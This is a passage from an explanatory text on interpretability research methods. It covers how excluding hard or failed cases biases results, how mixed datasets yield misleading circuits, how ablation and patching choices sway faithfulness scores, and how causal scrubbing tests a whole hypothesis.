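*How to make better forensic decisions* explains why allowing examiners to answer "inconclusive" affects their measured accuracy. An examiner with this option in effect sets two cut-offs on a scale of similarity. They make an identification above the upper one and an elimination below the lower one. The hard cases lie in between, so setting them aside leaves the easy ones. *A call for open science in forensics* adds that examiners place these cut-offs differently, which directly changes their measured accuracy. A researcher who drops ambiguous prompts is also free to choose the cut-off for ambiguity.

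*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports results with and without "inconclusive" answers. The 228 examiners gave that answer in 21.1% of 1,811 comparisons, close to the fifth of prompts dropped in the example above. They correctly eliminated 99.1% of the pairs from different guns when inconclusive answers were excluded, but 63.5% when those answers were included in the total. The gap is so large because examiners answered "inconclusive" for 35.9% of pairs from different guns, compared with 6.5% of pairs from the same gun.

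Leaving out inconclusive answers also hid a difference between two types of gun. When examiners compared cartridge cases from the same gun, they correctly identified 99.8% of pairs from one type and 100% from the other. Counting inconclusive answers lowered the rates to 87.4% and 99.3%, so the first type was much harder to judge. An account of a language model could likewise seem to work equally well on two kinds of prompt if the researcher drops most of the difficult prompts of one kind.

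The share of inconclusive answers may also change with the setting. A crime laboratory in Houston slipped test samples into its examiners' routine casework. According to a 2025 analysis that Undark describes, examiners who recognized a sample as a test were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. Other researchers dispute the finding, which rests on a small group of examiners, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. Similarly, a researcher studying a language model may find 80% coverage on templates but much less on prompts that users write.

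The dispute is partly about which question to answer. A court that has received an identification needs to know how often identifications are wrong, and inconclusive answers don't affect that rate, but they do have to be counted when judging how often the method finds the truth. Cases where an account declines to predict should be treated the same way. But an examiner doing casework answers "inconclusive" without knowing the truth, while a researcher who drops prompts after comparing the account with the model has already seen the result, which makes the exclusion harder to justify.

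### Keeping only what the model gets right

Interpretability researchers often study only the cases a model answers correctly, and a study of a chess network shows why they do this and what they can miss. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero considers future moves. The engine normally combines the network with a separate search program. The researchers left that program out, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

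*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests Leela on 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of an initial 900,000 that each had a single winning line of play. The researchers discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves, because such puzzles might not require look-ahead. This step removed most of the puzzles. They also discarded puzzles in which the small network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, so that the line of play would be predictable. Finally, they required Leela itself to give at least 50% to each of the player's correct moves.

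The small network's result on a puzzle can be computed without running Leela, but the requirement that Leela solve the puzzle depends on Leela's own output. Jenner and colleagues justified this requirement by saying that if Leela fails, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line internally. They chose their thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve the interpretability results. They claimed only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, which a filtered set of puzzles can show.

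The filter still affects how to interpret Jenner and colleagues' results. They trained a probe, a simple model, to predict the player's next move after the current one from Leela's activations. It reached 92% accuracy, but they tested it on puzzles that Leela solves and where the line of play is predictable. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original set. They report that most of their effects are much stronger in such puzzles. Across the full filtered set, disabling a single link in one attention head had a much larger effect than disabling the head's other 4,095 links together, but in the remaining 17% of puzzles it had a smaller one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found that the network's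 look-ahead varies a great deal with the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, went back to puzzles that the network gets wrong. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped at each layer, and looked for puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. With otherwise the same filters, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. When they repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead worked much as before, though with somewhat smaller effects. Later layers, which increasingly favor safe moves, had overridden its result. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

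The reason for excluding failures was therefore wrong for thousands of puzzles, because the network represented the best line and then played something else. An account on which the network looks ahead and plays what it finds would fit the solved puzzles and fail on all the forgotten ones, though its description of the look-ahead could be correct for both. The filter hid a second mechanism that sometimes decides the move. The forgotten puzzles are also a selected set, so they can't show what happens when no layer finds the right move.

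### One dataset, several mechanisms

A researcher can also be misled without excluding anything, if the prompts in a dataset don't all depend on the same mechanism. Standard methods for finding circuits score how much each connection contributes on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-scoring connections. They return one circuit whether or not the model handles all the prompts the same way.

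Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the object in a given box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the model with all its components ablated. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta.

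| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixed dataset does well on both. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the one for entity binding, 15% only in the one for addition, and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know that the dataset was mixed could see the high scores and describe a single mechanism that doesn't exist.

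The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of items or the subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They then tested whether the circuits for two variants of a task worked on each other's prompts. Across three models, both circuits worked in only 43 of 136 pairs, one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs had both circuits work. A circuit found with one set of templates may therefore fail on sentences that a person would consider examples of the same task.

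Rai and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are entirely different. When only one circuit of a pair transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms.

The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before looking for circuits. It records which connections contribute on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar patterns, and finds one circuit per cluster. When tasks were deliberately mixed, the method separated them completely. It also put the two variants into different clusters in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, while random grouping produced such a division in two. For the other pairs,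 clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

Grouping prompts also requires a way to assign new ones to a cluster, and Rai and colleagues leave open how best to do this. Until someone can assign a prompt without first seeing which circuit fits it, choosing the best-fitting circuit for each prompt would be circular in the same way as dropping the cases where the account fails.

### Choosing which successes to publish

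Readers of a published circuit rarely learn how many attempts failed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, is an exception. The researchers used attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to its response. To build each graph, they replaced the model's MLPs with a larger set of easier-to-interpret components, called features, then drew the main influences among the features active on the prompt. They say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried.

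That figure is a loose measure of coverage. Lindsey and colleagues say it is hard to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" is their own judgment. It isn't an agreement rate, because even in the successful cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their published examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. For example, they found that the model picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, but found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the features.

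One success is enough to support a claim that a mechanism exists, but a claim about how the model usually works must also account for the failures. The three-quarters of prompts without a satisfying graph could involve the same mechanisms as the published cases, more complicated ones, or something entirely different.

An outsider would have trouble detecting a less candid selection. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this problem for explanations that tell a person what would have changed a model's decision. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the best available one by a criterion fixed in advance. But an auditor sees only the criterion the provider states, and the provider may have chosen it after seeing the results.

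In one of their examples, a model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted her if she were a man earning €28,000. It would also have accepted her if she had a permanent job, earned €26,000 and were a year older. If the criterion is to change as few facts as possible, the explanation that mentions gender is better, since it changes two facts and the other changes three. If the criterion is to minimize the total size of the changes on a common scale, the other explanation is better, with a total of 1.025 compared with 1.044. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at both results and then announce the second criterion, which is reasonable in itself.

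Hinns and colleagues tested how well auditors with different levels of access could detect such choices. Even auditors with full access to the procedure often failed, because legitimate choices of method and settings changed the quality of the explanations more than cherry-picking did. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard procedures and constraints set in advance over attempts to catch cherry-picking later. The study did not cover circuits, but circuit researchers have similar freedom in choosing templates, ablation methods, faithfulness measures and circuit size. A reader who reruns the published code may confirm the reported figure without learning how many other combinations the researchers tried.

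### Remedies and their limits

A researcher can preregister the exclusion rule, which means recording it publicly before running the model on the test prompts, so that the rule can't be tailored to the failures. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they fixed the labels and groupings of features before testing them with interventions, though they did not preregister their hypotheses. Preregistration is easier to get around in this field than in medicine because running a model takes little time or money, so a researcher can try twenty rules in private and register the one that worked. Having someone else write the test prompts guards against this better than preregistration does. Neither safeguard helps if everyone agrees to study a narrow set of sentences.

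Reporting coverage beside agreement takes very little effort, and readers can use the two numbers to work out the bounds. But a single coverage figure can mislead whether it is low or high. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their puzzles, mostly because the rest were too easy to be informative. Wang and colleagues kept all their indirect object sentences because their templates had already ruled out the difficult ones. It is more useful to report how many cases each exclusion rule removed and how the researcher built the original set.

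Researchers can also give results with and without exclusions, as Guyll and colleagues did, and publish the raw counts. Monson and colleagues defended their treatment of inconclusive answers, but anyone can calculate the alternatives from their counts. For language models, researchers first have to decide what agreement means on the excluded prompts. If the account gives no prediction for a prompt, that prompt should count as a miss in any claim about the whole set. If the model's top two answers are nearly tied, a trivial change in wording may reverse them, so a match or mismatch means little. The bounds are still valid in that case, even if no single figure is reliable.

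Finally, researchers can illustrate an account with examples drawn at random from the full set, including cases where the account fails. If Lindsey and colleagues had chosen their case studies this way, about three in four would have had graphs they could not interpret satisfactorily. Random examples represent typical cases fairly but often miss rare ones. If an account fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing no failures.

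## What ablation and patching can show

Even on a fair set of prompts, an agreement figure measures only how well the account matches the model's outputs. To support a localization or completeness claim, researchers have to intervene inside the model and see which parts the behavior depends on. Their main tools are ablation and activation patching, a form of ablation in which the replacement value comes from another prompt.

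### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Suppose we want to test the indirect object circuit on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". We also need a reference prompt, which has the same form but lacks the information that determines the answer. A sentence with three different names will do. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store (cache) the activation of every component.
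2. Run the model on the original prompt, overwriting the activation of each component outside the circuit with the stored one.
3. Let the circuit's own components compute as usual from whatever now reaches them.
4. Compare the final logits with those of the untouched model.

If the model still prefers "Mary" about as strongly as before, the circuit is sufficient for the behavior, at least with these replacements in the rest of the model. To test whether the circuit is necessary, we overwrite its components and leave the others alone. If the preference disappears, the rest of the model can't produce it without the circuit.

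As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, researchers can also start from the reference prompt and insert activations from the original prompt, which makes four tests in all.

| Prompt the model runs on | What the researcher overwrites | Result the account predicts | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything outside the circuit | The preference for "Mary" survives | Sufficiency |
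| Original | The circuit | The preference disappears | Necessity |
| Reference | The circuit | The preference appears | Sufficiency |
| Reference | Everything outside the circuit | No preference appears | Necessity |

The two sufficiency tests aren't equally strict. When we insert the circuit's activations into a run on the reference prompt, information from the original prompt can spread through connections the circuit doesn't include. Overwriting everything outside the circuit can prevent this.

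A circuit can also be sufficient without being necessary. In the imagined model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either one is enough, so removing one changes nothing. Conversely, GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs after its first layer, but perhaps only because those MLPs do something every language task needs.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran both kinds of test on circuits that an agent found by learning to delete connections from GPT-2 small. For the task of completing "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", the agent kept 628 of roughly 32,000 connections. Those 628 reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated the behavior.

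### Scoring a circuit

To compare circuits, researchers often put the result of a sufficiency test on a common scale:

F = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

Here s(M) is the full model's average score on some measure, s(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and s(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Suppose the measure is the logit difference between the two names, and s(M) is 3.5, s(C) is 2.9 and s(∅) is 0.5. Then F is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is a simpler ratio, s(C)/s(M), which would be 83% in this example.

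F exceeds 1 when the circuit outscores the model. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. If our circuit scored 4.1 without them, F would be 1.2. The circuit would be better at the task than GPT-2 small but a less accurate account of the model. F can also fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than no circuit.

Scores above and below 1 can cancel out in an average. Khadka avoids this by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is zero if they are identical and grows the more they differ. The score is 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. It can't exceed 1 because any departure from the model's predictions lowers it, even one that favors the right answer.

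### What to put in a component's place

These scores are meaningful only if the researcher says what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose a head outputs 5.2 when Mary's name comes first and 4.8 when John's does, and later components rely on its output being near 5. The table shows four ways to ablate it.

| Method | Replacement | Assumption | How it can disturb the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero is a neutral value | Later components lose the usual 5 as well as the order of the names |
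| Mean ablation | 5, the average over reference prompts | The average reveals nothing about the current prompt | A real activation has many numbers, and their averages may form a combination that never occurs |
| Resampling ablation | 4.8 or 5.2, from another prompt | A value that is normal on one prompt is harmless on another | It can indicate the wrong order and conflict with what other components indicate |
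| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least harm | A component matters only as much as the best constant falls short of it | The constant may be a value the head never outputs, and may help in ways the head didn't |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they instead replaced activations with their averages over a set of reference prompts. Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts determines what is removed. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the averages would still have contained the information that a name occurs twice, because that is true of every original sentence. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template to keep the grammar the same.

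Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may cause the model to treat the prompt as a different one or may combine signals that never occur together. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needs the component. They introduced optimal ablation to reduce spoofing. It replaces the component's value with a constant trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average, because the expected harm from a random replacement is an average over the values drawn, and the best constant does at least as well as that average.

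On the indirect object task, optimally ablating a typical head or MLP did 33% as much harm as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. By Li and Janson's argument, the extra harm from the other methods is entirely spoofing. The choice of method also affects how good the published circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a 29% lower error than the published one. Under the other methods they tried, even smaller circuits had errors about 85% lower, which would suggest that the published circuit is a poor choice.

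Under optimal ablation, part of a circuit's score may be due to the constants rather than the circuit, because researchers train the constants to make the ablated model do well. The constants can't encode which names appear in a particular prompt, but they might, for example, make the model more likely to output a name.

### When other components compensate

A component can matter a lot in normal operation and still seem unimportant when a researcher removes it. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference of 3.5, and when we disable it, other heads add an extra 1.8. The difference falls by only 0.2, or about 6%. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup name movers are the best-known case. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small learned it through dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this. *Is This the Subspace You Are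 Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work that found similar backup behavior in larger language models, where it caused patching experiments to miss important components.

One remedy is path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers. It replaces a head's output only on the direct route to the logits, so other heads can't respond to the change. Comparing the result with ordinary ablation shows how much the other heads compensate.

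Self-repair can also make a sufficiency test misleading. A circuit that includes the backup heads but not the name movers would probably pass, because the test disables the name movers and so activates the backups. The result would show that the backup heads can do the copying, although the name movers do it when the model runs normally.

Wang and colleagues defined completeness and minimality to catch such mistakes. Let L be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit, and K a set of components that we remove from both. The circuit is complete if

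|L(C without K) − L(M without K)|

is small for every K inside C. If C is one of two identical circuits, we can take K to be all of C, which leaves C with nothing while the model still works. This is the test that the published circuit failed in the worst case.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For every component v in C, there must be some K that makes

|L(C without K and v) − L(C without K)|

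large. K matters here because of redundancy. If C contains both of the identical circuits, removing one component changes nothing until we disable the other circuit. Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for each of their 26 heads, but "large" could mean as little as 1% of the model's logit difference. This shows that each head can have some effect, which is a low bar.

### How much the score depends on the method

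Miller and colleagues systematically studied how faithfulness scores depend on such choices. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose how finely to divide the model and whether to overwrite whole components or single connections. They also choose which token positions to include, whether to start from the original or the reference prompt, and whether to overwrite the circuit or its surroundings. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and each used a different combination.

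For the indirect object circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and overwriting every token position gave lower scores than overwriting only those outside the circuit. Overwriting connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The original account describes particular connections at particular positions, so a test at that level of detail fits it best, but the median score on that test was well over 100%.

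The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 67%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores on the same circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

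Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, and the model fails. Both results are correct, and the researcher has to decide whether tracking positions is part of the behavior. Likewise, a circuit for indirect objects may or may not include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that part's contribution even if the circuit leaves it out, while zero ablation tests whether the circuit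 includes it.

### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from transformers with known programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

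Three of the tests are strict. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still depend statistically on the full model's, which would mean the remaining model still contains relevant information. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one added at random. The circuits with known programs did well. Of the other four, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed two tests and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one, both in small transformers. The indirect object circuit failed all three. So did a circuit for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

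In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones built from paths running from the model's input to its output. Khadka also tested random circuits of the same size as the discovered ones and found them unfaithful. This is unsurprising, because a few hundred random connections are unlikely to include everything a task needs. Shi and colleagues made their random circuits larger, and the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the model. This is good evidence that the two circuits capture something real about the model, even though both failed the strict tests.

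The circuits were also larger than necessary. Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, or about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

The results of removing a circuit were harder to interpret. For each of the four circuits found in trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks, it also did more damage than replacing all the model's activations with those from a matched prompt. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros. The reason may be that activations taken entirely from another prompt do less harm than a mixture from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

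### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits and to search for them automatically. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher faithfulness predicts which of two circuits of the same size is better. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness had the lower count.

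Geng and colleagues began with pairs of circuits that no search method had produced. They took a known circuit and swapped some of its parts for others, from a single part up to 75% of them, keeping the size constant. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs on four tasks in trained language models. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the preferred circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. But mean ablation did worse than zero ablation when they compared the published indirect object circuit with its edited versions, misranking 33.9% of pairs compared with 3.9%.

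They then ran four automated methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, ACDC tries removing connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss under resampling |
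|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows how much worse the preferred circuit was in the misranked pairs. Under resampling, these losses are small, equivalent to one or two prompts in 100, so chance probably accounts for some of the 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs misranked. Chance can't explain the large losses elsewhere, such as an average of 11.8 points for Edge-SP under zero ablation. Changing the measure didn't help much. Scores based on logit or probability differences still misranked 16% to 18% of the discovered pairs under resampling.

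Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the whole model, but the test replaces many of those signals with ones from another prompt, an average or zeros. A circuit can score well by coping with these unusual inputs rather than doing what the model does. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the preferred circuit was at least half a point worse and the error recurred on new prompts. They then restored the model's normal signals on some connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. This reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had come from resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough to reverse it.

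This is strong evidence that the altered signals contributed to these errors. The signals may not cause 96% of all misrankings, though, because the researchers selected persistent cases and tried up to 50 restorations on each. The researchers did confirm each success on prompts they hadn't used in the search. They also acknowledge that restoration isn't a better way to score circuits, since the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

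Geng and colleagues measured circuit quality under resampling, so their measure is also open to question. They count a circuit as better if it gives the model's answer more often when the rest of the model carries activations from other prompts, which makes the measure subject to context distortion too. The rise to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero replacement and resampling give different results about which circuits are good, but it doesn't by itself show that resampling is right. Geng and colleagues accept that matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit contains the real mechanism. Still, their results are a reason not to rely on small differences in faithfulness, or on rankings that change with the ablation method. Causal scrubbing addresses part of the problem by using a full hypothesis to determine which activations a researcher may swap.

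### Patching along a single direction

Researchers can also patch only part of an activation, since the information they are looking for may lie in a weighted combination of its numbers, called a direction. They replace the activation's component along that direction with the component from another prompt, leaving the rest unchanged. This is an interchange intervention if they also check that the output changes as their account predicts. They often find the direction by training it to have the desired effect on the output.

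Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction can control the model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Their example is a small network that copies its input. Given x, it computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then the output

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃. The input changes h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Running the network on 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we patch h₃ from the second run into the first, we get (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. If we instead patch along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along it, so we add 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

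This patch works as well as the correct one, although neither h₁ nor h₂ carries the signal to the output. The inputs differ along h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch transfers that difference to h₂, which is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. To detect it in a real model, they remove the part of the direction that can't affect later computation and patch along what remains. If the patch loses most of its effect, the effect depended on the disconnected part.

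They applied this check to GPT-2 small, looking for the signal that marks the position of the repeated name. They trained one direction in an MLP layer that the published account considers unimportant, and another in the residual stream, where the signal should be.

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
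| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, while patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. Removing the part of that direction that is disconnected from the model's output also eliminated most of the effect. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal.

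Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that networks often spread information across many numbers, some of which have no effect later in the network, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the small network, they apply the check to h₃ itself and calculate that the output falls from 5 to 1.8, which would make the correct direction an illusion too.

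That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as we would for any other patch, the output is 5 and the gap disappears. But the example doesn't support the check either, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Removing the disconnected part of either patch leaves that direction, so both patches pass the check. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this network are arbitrary, since rotating the coordinates can swap the directions' roles. They argue that doing the same in GPT-2 small would mix separate components.

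Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same rates of switched answers as the original, 4% for the MLP layer and 70% for the residual stream, but they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. A patch can reduce the preference for the right name by about half without changing the answer, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to a behavior, so one that accounts for nearly half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

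A successful patch shows what a direction can do to the output, but not whether the model normally uses it that way. For a localization claim, that limit matters more than the choice of word. The residual stream direction does better by both groups' standards, because patching it changes most answers and still works when the direction's disconnected part is removed.

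## How causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis

Causal scrubbing tests both a set of parts and the researcher's description of what they do, whereas ablation tests only the parts. Researchers write down what each part computes, work out which activations should be interchangeable, and swap them all at once. If the description is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Redwood wanted tests that follow mechanically from a hypothesis, because interpretability researchers had been choosing their own experiments for each account and judging the results themselves.

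### The hypothesis and its permitted swaps

A hypothesis here is an account written precisely enough for a computer to test. It has three parts, (G, I, c):

- G is the model's computational graph. Its nodes are computations, and its arrows show which results feed into which later ones. Researchers may regroup the model's computations, for example by merging many heads into one node, as long as the output stays the same on every input in the dataset.
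- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- c is a map that matches each node of I to its own node in G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their counterparts.

If a node of G has no counterpart in I, the researcher considers it unimportant. The map implies only that if two inputs have the same value for a feature, the matching activations should be interchangeable. It doesn't specify how an activation encodes the feature.

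Redwood's example is a model that receives three numbers and has to answer true or false. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, and part D takes the OR of the two, which is true if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number don't matter. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7) and the correct answer is "true". The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing inputs at random from those the hypothesis permits:

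1. D should represent "true", since 5 and 6 are both greater than 3. D should represent the same thing on any input where at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so the algorithm picks one, say (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds. The algorithm picks another input on which it succeeds, say (6, 1, 2).
3. On (8, 0, 4), B's check fails. The algorithm picks another input on which it fails, say (1, 2, 9).
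4. A should use only the first number, so it keeps the 6 and gets its other numbers from a random input, say (2, 7, 5). It therefore runs on (6, 7, 5). B keeps the 2 and gets its other numbers from (9, 3, 1), so it runs on (9, 2, 1).
5. C shouldn't matter, so it runs on any input at all, say (0, 4, 8).

D then computes its result from these three activations, and the researchers compare the model's answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7). B's check succeeded on the reference input but fails after the swaps. This makes no difference if D takes an OR, but if the model is more confident when both numbers are greater than 3, the swap will change its output and the hypothesis will score lower.

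The algorithm repeats this with many reference inputs and averages the results. If one part feeds several later parts, the algorithm computes it separately for each, using different inputs. It uses activations from other inputs to test the claim that a part carries no relevant information. Setting the part to zero or to its average would instead test what happens when the part stops varying.

### The score and the parenthesis checker

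Redwood usually measures performance by loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The score for a hypothesis is

recovered performance = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_model is the intact model's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is a baseline. For the first test, the baseline was the model's loss after the researchers had shuffled the correct answers at random. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%, so they are not literally a fraction of anything.

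The first test used a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced sequence, such as (()), each opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one. Equal numbers of each kind aren't enough, since )( has one of each but is unbalanced. The basic hypothesis names three attention heads. Two check that the numbers are equal and that the first parenthesis is an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth, counted from right to left, never becomes negative. A negative depth would mean that a parenthesis opens and never closes.

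The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information. For example, they claimed that the first two heads read from a single position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the depth-checking head gets its information | 84% |
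| All of these claims | 72% |

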